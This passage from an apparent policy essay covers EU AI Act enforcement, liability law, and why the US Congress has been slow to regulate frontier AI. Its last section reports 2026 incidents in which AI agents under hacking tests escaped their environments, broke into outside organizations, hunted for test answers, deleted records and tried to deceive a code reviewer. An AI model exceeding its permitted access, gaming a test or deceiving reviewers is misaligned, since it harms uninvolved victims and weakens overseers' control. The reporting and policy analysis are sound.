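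Losing European customers would be a greater threat than the fine. If Europe supplied a fifth of the company's $40 billion gain, a permanent ban there would cost it up to $8 billion. Adding the fine would bring the possible loss to $9.5 billion, so an 11% chance of both penalties would be enough to make the testing worthwhile.

As in California, a developer that obeyed the rules would owe no fine after a catastrophe, so the Act reduces the risk only to the extent that the Commission demands good precautions. The Act also has a drawback for the public, since Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks late while developers complete the required work.

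The AI Office has few people to enforce the rules. Before its new powers began, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, which competes for specialists with the companies it regulates. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American business. The American steamboat law of 1838 achieved little partly because its inspectors were weak, and the AI Act could fail in the same way.

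### What the EU delayed or dropped

Companies kept trying to delay the Act after it passed. In July 2025, Airbus, Mistral and dozens of other European companies asked for a two-year pause. A trade group that includes Alphabet, Meta and Apple lobbied for a more relaxed approach, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission refused to pause, saying it had "legal deadlines established in a legal text", Foo (2025) reported in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*.

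In September 2025 a Commission official again ruled out "an overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). But two months later Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, announced "targeted amendments", as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*. The Commission proposed postponing the rules on sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, by up to 16 months from August 2026, and the rules on AI inside products, such as medical devices, by up to 12 months from August 2027.

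The European Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards, a reasonable ground because companies cannot follow standards that have not been written. The EU adopted the amending law on July 8, 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The timetable for the rules on the most powerful models did not change, so the amendments matter more for harms such as unfair hiring than for catastrophic risk.

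The EU also abandoned a proposed law that would have helped victims sue. Under the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, a court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a developer had breached its duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the harm. Both provisions would have raised q, the chance in Shavell's model that an injurer faces a successful claim. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

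Fines under the AI Act do not compensate anyone. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new liability rules with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

The revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It applies to products that enter the market from December 9, 2026, and makes manufacturers strictly liable, but only for harm from defective products. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

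People can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data, but not for property or data that they use only for work. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. The directive sets no cap on damages, unlike the American law on nuclear accidents, but a developer cannot pay more than it owns.

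Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company whose computers an AI agent had broken into. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have covered claims by companies. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by arguing that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defense. This defense could be a serious obstacle for victims of a new kind of AI failure.

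Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that another possible defense is that a product left the manufacturer's control against the manufacturer's will. He questioned whether a developer should escape liability just by showing that it did not want an accident, or should also have to show what it did to prevent one.

### Does the Act cover models under test?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from their tests and hacked other organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and requested more information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Among other things, it asked whether the companies ran models in environments the models could not break out of.

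According to *AI scientific panel* (European Commission), the Commission's expert advisers held a special meeting about loss of control on October 9. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

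Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes a similar exclusion in the Act's article on scope. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

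The Commission told Soares in September that a developer's duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. An unnamed Commission official took a narrower position in October, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

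Other parts of the Act support the Commission's case. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if their duties began only at sale. Developers must also notify the Commission when they learn that a model will cross the compute threshold, possibly before they finish training it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that an exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. These provisions make the Commission's case plausible, though it is stronger against a developer that later sells the model in Europe than against one that never does.

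Whether the Act covers testing also affects which incidents companies must report. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. If the Act does not cover testing, OpenAI may not have owed the Commission a report.

The exemption makes little economic sense for the most powerful models. An escaped agent can do the same damage to outsiders whether or not its developer has started selling it. Universities and small companies need room to experiment, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warned that the Act could already reach some of their research. But few of them train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission could supervise frontier testing without burdening most researchers.

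Taking a model off the European market would not necessarily prevent another escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could say it had fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He suggested that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until its developer had dealt with the safety problems.

The Commission's interpretation of the Act does not bind the courts. If the Commission fines either company, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Only that court can settle whether the Act covers an escape during testing.

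## Why Congress has been slow to regulate frontier AI

Most frontier developers are American, but by the November 2026 elections the US Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk comparable to the European Union's AI Act, or even to California's disclosure law. People usually blame industry money, the lack of a disaster, fear of China, a shortage of expertise, or a dispute over how far states may regulate AI. Money probably explains less than critics of the industry think. The dispute over the states explains more, and no disaster had forced Congress to settle it before the summer of 2026.

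### The record from 2023 to June 2026

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Congress held hearings but passed nothing, so President Joe Biden asked companies for promises. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names the seven that agreed that July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test the security of models before release, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity, but the commitments carried no penalties.

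Biden's executive order of October 2023 was binding. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, it required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a threshold California's legislators later adopted) and to share the results of their safety tests. But a president can cancel a predecessor's orders, and Donald Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

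Republicans in Congress then tried to have federal law override state AI laws (federal pre-emption) without offering a federal safety law in exchange. A clause in their 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated the ban down to five years with some exemptions, but the deal fell through during the final night of voting, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

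House Republican leaders considered adding an override of state AI laws to the annual defense bill that November, as the Center for American Progress noted in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, but that attempt failed too. Trump acted without Congress on December 11. His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws.

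An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration had to persuade judges or state politicians. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. The law has little to do with catastrophes, but Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that it was the only state law the order had singled out. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Fiefia campaigned on his defiance and won his race for the state senate.

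In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override state laws. The most serious reply came on June 4, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. Much of it copies California's, including the 10²⁶ threshold, the published safety frameworks and the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The main differences are:

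- **Audits:** Every six months, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed independent auditor. The auditor would see unredacted documents and judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it followed them.
- **Near misses:** Developers would have to report some dangerous incidents even if nobody was hurt. But the draft leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, which California's law covers.
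- **Fines:** The maximum is $1 million for each day of a violation, so one that lasted a year could cost $365 million.
- **Override:** For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws such as those on negligence would still apply.

The audits would have been an advance, since California's legislators had removed them from their own bill. But the draft had not become law by the November election.

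### Olson's theory of lobbying

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. In a large group, each member benefits from a campaign whether or not they help pay for it, so most do not help.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $1 billion each and spare 340 million Americans an expected $20 billion of harm, or about $59 each. The country would gain a net $15 billion. A lobbying campaign that raised the chance of defeating the rule by ten percentage points would be worth $100 million to each developer, so any one of them could profit from funding it alone if it cost less than that. A citizen who gave $59 to support the rule would change the odds so little that their expected return would be far less than a cent.

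Lobbying spending fits this pattern. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million over the same three months. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in first-quarter lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations, although much of that concerned social media and other subjects.

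However, these totals are small compared with what the industry has at stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $37 million on federal lobbying between the start of 2024 and September 2026, and Anthropic's share sale raised more than 3,000 times as much. The three companies spent about half of the $37 million in 2026, after Congress had already gone three years without passing a law.

The industry's worst defeat is harder to explain with Olson's theory. The proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House's technology advisers supported it, but the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it. The ban's opponents were well organized, but few were ordinary citizens. They included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general,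 according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. State officials had their own power to protect, which gave them the kind of concentrated interest that Olson thought would win.

A defender of the theory could reply that stopping a law is much easier than passing one. A bill can fail in committee, in either chamber or by veto, so a lobby too weak to win new privileges may still be strong enough to block new duties. This is plausible but hard to test, because successful lobbying would then appear mainly as inaction, which could have other causes.

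### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who was elected to Congress. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The center campaigns for stricter limits on political money and argues that such sums drown out the public.

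The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, favors light regulation and a single national standard. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First favors stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

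Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so Leading the Future gained little from the result.

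Both networks had excellent records in other primaries. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reported that Leading the Future had by then backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won and one had lost. These records are weak evidence of the networks' influence, because many of those candidates would have won anyway. They may still be grateful for the support. The technology writer Molly White, who tracks this spending, calls the strategy "back the winners".

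The networks grew more cautious as the public turned against AI. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was the $4.8 million two groups spent to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost by about four points to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Democrats won control of Congress, and Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left.

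AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Most of the money spent on those losses came from the cryptocurrency industry, so the results are better evidence about that industry's spending than about AI's. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

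Super PAC spending may still have frightened some lawmakers away from the subject, which election results would not show. But it cannot explain why Congress passed nothing in 2023 and 2024, because neither super PAC network existed then. Supporters of regulation have also spent money. Public First outspent its rival in the year's most expensive House primary, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

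### Many worried voters, few who vote on it

Most Americans have favored stricter AI rules since at least 2023. In a YouGov poll that year for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, while 9% wanted AI to develop as fast as possible. Large majorities of both parties supported the rules.

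But Gallup also regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in 2025 about 1% or fewer named anything to do with technology. A member of Congress who ignored AI could therefore expect to lose almost no votes over it, even though most voters would disagree.

This changed in 2026, though the new issue was electricity and land rather than catastrophe. AI models run in data centers, large buildings full of computers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes opposition to building them as one of the campaign's most discussed topics. In a Gallup poll that May, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data center in their area. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November.

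Both data centers and frontier models create externalities. People living near a planned data center know they are affected, can see the site and may each lose a good deal, so they organize, as Olson would predict. The risk that a rogue model might kill people is shared by everybody, and nobody knows when it might happen. Politicians learned in 2026 that voters would punish them over AI, but they did not learn that voters would punish them for failing to audit frontier models.

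### No disaster to respond to

The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea of the focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997), using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as cases. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It is harmful or could clearly cause greater harm later, and the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. It helps people who already wanted a change, because they no longer have to argue that the danger exists.

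By June 2026, AI had harmed people through bad chatbot advice, fraud and fake images, but no frontier model had caused deaths on a large scale. The boiler law of 1838 and the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 all followed disasters, so the theory predicts that Congress would wait for one before regulating frontier AI.

Congress acted on one AI harm with visible victims. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake images of them told Congress about it in person. The House passed the bill 409 to 2 that spring, while broader AI bills made no progress.

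The theory fits other legislatures less well. European lawmakers extended their AI Act to general-purpose models after the release of a popular product, and California and New York passed their laws without any catastrophe. Congress itself prepared for nuclear accidents before a commercial reactor had caused one. Legislatures can therefore act early, but in each of these cases they had another reason to act. European lawmakers already had a nearly finished bill, nuclear companies refused to build without a law, and California's legislators represented a state where AI was already a leading subject.

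A disaster also makes room for an issue on Congress's crowded agenda. In April, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described an AI law as unlikely because Congress also had to deal with a war with Iran, government funding and an election. Congress could not put these off as it seemingly could AI regulation.

### Fear of losing to China

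Trump's December order described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and concluded that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation". Supporters of the Obernolte–Trahan draft used the same argument in favor of legislation. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

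The race models give this worry some support, because a side that slows down alone may lose the race and still suffer a disaster caused by the other side. Many lawmakers are probably sincere in this worry, and classified briefings on Chinese progress may have given them reasons for it that outsiders cannot see.

But the argument applies only to rules that slow development. Requiring AI companies to report incidents, or barring them from firing whistleblowers, would take them almost no time, and Congress had passed neither measure by June 2026. Houchin herself supported twice-yearly audits. China also regulates its own developers. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Those rules are mainly about political censorship, but they still add delay.

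The Senate's vote is further evidence that the fear of losing to China is not decisive. Supporters of the ten-year moratorium warned that state laws would help China win, but 99 senators voted to let the states keep them. The China argument seems to be more useful to people who already oppose a rule than persuasive to anyone else.

### A shortage of expertise

In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions. The government's main team for testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a small office within the Commerce Department. Representative Scott Franklin of Florida, one of the draft's sponsors, said he was seeking more money for CAISI so that the government could keep pace with AI.

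AI has advanced faster than the rules. When Biden signed his order in 2023, its threshold of 10²⁶ operations was higher than the computing used for any publicly known model. Three years later, Anthropic could advance the frontier without reaching it. Because Congress takes several years to pass a bill, it will have trouble writing technical limits that still make sense when they take effect.

Still, Congress doesn't seem to have lacked ideas. Members had introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress by October 2026, about half of them meant to reduce harms. Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, co-chaired a House task force that published 89 recommendations in December 2024. California's legislature wrote an AI law with a much smaller staff.

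A legislature can also leave the details to experts. Congress did this in 1852, when it let nine supervising inspectors write further rules for steamboats. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would similarly let the Commerce Department decide which changes to a model count as substantial and have CAISI recommend new definitions every year from 2028. Lack of expertise is therefore a poor explanation for not legislating, though it is a good reason to make a law flexible. It matters most in deciding how much danger to allow, which is harder than settling the technical details.

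### Who should decide, the states or Washington

Every serious attempt at a federal law has run into a dispute over whether it should override state laws. AI companies and the White House want a single set of national rules. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, states had nearly 100 AI laws in force in mid-2025 and nearly 1,000 more under consideration, so the burden of following them all is a fair concern. State officials and safety groups answer that Congress might override the only rules that exist and put little in their place.

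The Obernolte–Trahan draft offered to trade federal audits for a three-year override of state laws, and it satisfied neither side. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding the states a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group was already running advertisements against the idea in Trahan's home state. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet of major federal action, but found that industry and labor groups also opposed it.

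The division is mostly between people who trust Congress to write a strong national rule and people who don't, rather than between Republicans who favor business and Democrats who favor regulation. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI policy and found the two parties' averages close on safety and regulation, and far apart only on data centers. Republican governors helped defeat the moratorium. Three of the draft's six sponsors were Democrats, and so were some of its critics.

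The dispute over whether federal law should override state law can evidently stop a popular bill on its own. Data privacy involves many of the same companies as AI, but no risk of catastrophe and less talk of China. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached a vote of the full House, largely because Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger law.

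The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows how such disputes can end. Congress had argued for about 15 years over who should pay for spills, and one of the main obstacles was whether a federal law would override stricter state laws. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and 17 months later Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states keep their own liability laws. Shipping and oil companies had the same lobbyists as before, but delay had become too embarrassing for their allies to defend. The dispute over state AI laws and the lack of an AI disaster are therefore best seen as one explanation, because the dispute hinders legislation and no disaster has forced Congress to settle it.

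### The case for waiting

Congress's delay may not be a failure. An early rule can address the wrong problem and stay in force long after the technology has changed, as Britain's Red Flag Acts did.

Rules can also protect big companies from smaller competitors. An audit program that costs $20 million a year would take 4% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only 0.04% for a company with $50 billion. Exempting smaller companies helps, but it gives them a reason to stay just below the exemption threshold. Buyers usually receive most of the benefit of new technology, so they would also bear most of the loss if rules delayed it.

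One argument against new legislation is that existing law already covers many of the harms AI can cause. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, people injured by a careless developer can sue, and fraud, hacking and discrimination are illegal whatever tools the offender uses. This argument is strong for ordinary harms but weak for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay for damage far beyond its assets.

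Whether waiting makes sense depends heavily on how hard a bad rule is to remove. Suppose there is an even chance that a danger is real. If it is real, a rule brings a net gain of $20 billion a year. If it is not, the rule wastes $10 billion a year. Everyone will know which is true in two years. Over 30 years, the results in billions of dollars are:

| | Danger is real | Danger is not real | Average |
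|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, and the rule is permanent | +600 | −300 | +150 |
| Wait two years, then decide | +560 | 0 | +280 |
| Act now, and the rule lapses after three years unless renewed | +600 | −30 | +285 |

Waiting is much better than a permanent rule but slightly worse than a temporary one. The strongest case for delay therefore assumes that legislators cannot or will not repeal their mistakes, and an expiry date weakens much of that case. The Obernolte–Trahan draft instead applied its three-year limit to the override of state laws.

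The example also assumes that two years of harm costs only $40 billion and that the country recovers. If those years carried even a 0.1% chance of a pandemic-sized disaster that the rule would have prevented, waiting would cost another $16 billion when the danger was real, or $8 billion on average. If they carried a chance of extinction, nobody could make up the loss later. Waiting will show whether the danger is real only if somebody tests the models and publishes the results, which is a reason to require disclosure early even if stricter rules come later.

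### How the ozone treaty overcame the same obstacles

Governments have restricted a profitable and popular technology before it had visibly killed anyone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise and destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and later amendments banned these CFCs.

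In May 1985, two years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, British scientists supplied something close to a focusing event. They reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s, and satellite images of the "ozone hole" soon appeared on television. At the time of the signing, nobody had died and scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were responsible. But the damage was measurable and getting worse, and people understood skin cancer. AI has no comparable image of harm, and although a company can publish a test in which a model helps with a dangerous task, skeptics can reasonably doubt that the result predicts anything outside the laboratory.

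Governments had few producers to persuade, since five companies made all the CFCs in the United States and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Olson's theory would predict that such a small group would resist fiercely, and for ten years it did. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely.

In 1986 DuPont changed its position and restarted its research on substitutes. It said they could be on sale in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and that September it announced that it would support an international limit on CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the more expensive replacements to the same customers. A lawsuit by environmentalists was also pushing the US government towards domestic rules. A worldwide limit, unlike a domestic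 one, would also bind DuPont's European competitors. The company did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, after the treaty, when a panel of scientists had firmly linked them to ozone loss.

The costs and benefits favored action on CFCs more clearly than they favor action on AI. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it gained by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did.

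Some of these conditions hold for frontier AI. There are few developers, several of them have asked for limits that would bind their rivals, and a growing number of state laws gives them a reason to want a single rule. But advanced models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, not 2% of it, and they have no safer substitute to sell to the same customers at a higher price. Inspectors could also measure CFCs by the ton as they left the factory, but legislators have so far measured AI models by the computing used to train them, and developers have already learned to make more capable models with less of it.

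## The AI agent breaches of 2026 and the American response

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, during testing, AI models had broken into other organizations' computers. Nobody died and the known damage was small, so the response tests whether a limited accident is enough to produce regulation. Senators soon discussed stricter rules than those in the House draft of June, but Congress had passed none of them 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure. By comparison, Congress passed the steamboat law of 1852 within 33 days of a disaster.

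### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, was the first to report a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, described an attack by an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent had taken many thousands of actions, and Hugging Face did not know whose model it ran on.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) identified the attackers as its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it said it had never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. The models left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts on other services.

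The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and believed this was true, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January.

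Anthropic first described the three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which seemed to think everything they attacked was part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It concluded that they had explained away considerable evidence that the targets were real, and had been reckless. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but for about six weeks the public had only the milder account, which came from the company that held the records. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has since agreed to investigate.

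| Breach | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face | By mid-July | July | July 21 |
| Claude models enter three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Claude model enters a fourth target | January | August | By September 10 |

Anthropic disclosed the first three cases within a week of finding them. Most of the delay came before it found them, because nobody had looked. The fourth case went undetected for about seven months, and Anthropic's first search missed it.

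### Who was harmed and who paid

The intruders at Hugging Face reached some internal data and several credentials that its services use. The company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public, but it had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire outside specialists, and its staff worked around the clock. When its investigators gave records of the attack to leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used a freely downloadable model instead.

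In Anthropic's most serious case, a Claude model downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records. Another victim was a security firm.

These breaches were externalities because the victims had no say in whether or how the developers ran the tests. Both developers described helping with investigations and repairs, but neither mentioned compensation in its July announcement. The tests also benefit the public, because developers must measure a model's hacking ability to know which safeguards it needs.

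Either company could easily have paid for damage on this scale, so the judgment-proof problem did not arise. Liability was still weak because q, the chance that a victim sues, was low. Anthropic reached two of its first three victims before it published its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without Anthropic's voluntary search, they would not have known they had anything to sue over, and the expected cost of harming them would have been close to zero.

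### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in total against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

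AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not escaped. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert on July 28 and found no resulting harm. It reported the incident on August 4.

Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That rate is not directly comparable with six in 141,006, because AISI repeated a single exercise with open internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. The actions were also not independent, since most came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

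The British case complicates the argument that developers take risks because others bear the cost. AISI does not sell models or compete to build them, yet it left agents on the open internet without anyone watching them live. It said it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved. The institute made an honest misjudgment, which may also explain some of the developers' carelessness. The government's own specialists were surprised, which also weakens one of Shavell's reasons for preferring safety rules to liability.

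### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Public alarm grew in September after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and on September 8 he wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

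Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Giving up the money suggests that he was sincere, though it does not make his forecasts correct. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

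### The Senate talks

Two days after Coxon's posts, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The main negotiators were the Republican majority leader, John Thune; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Aides and lobbyists described the terms under discussion to Reuters, whose accounts are Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, and Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*:

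- **Duty of care:** Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.
- **Power to block models:** The government could stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.
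- **Override of state laws:** States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

The first two terms resemble those in the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. They go well beyond the June House draft, which relied on disclosure and private audits. A duty of care would let the government act against a developer whose safety plan was weak, even if the developer followed it.

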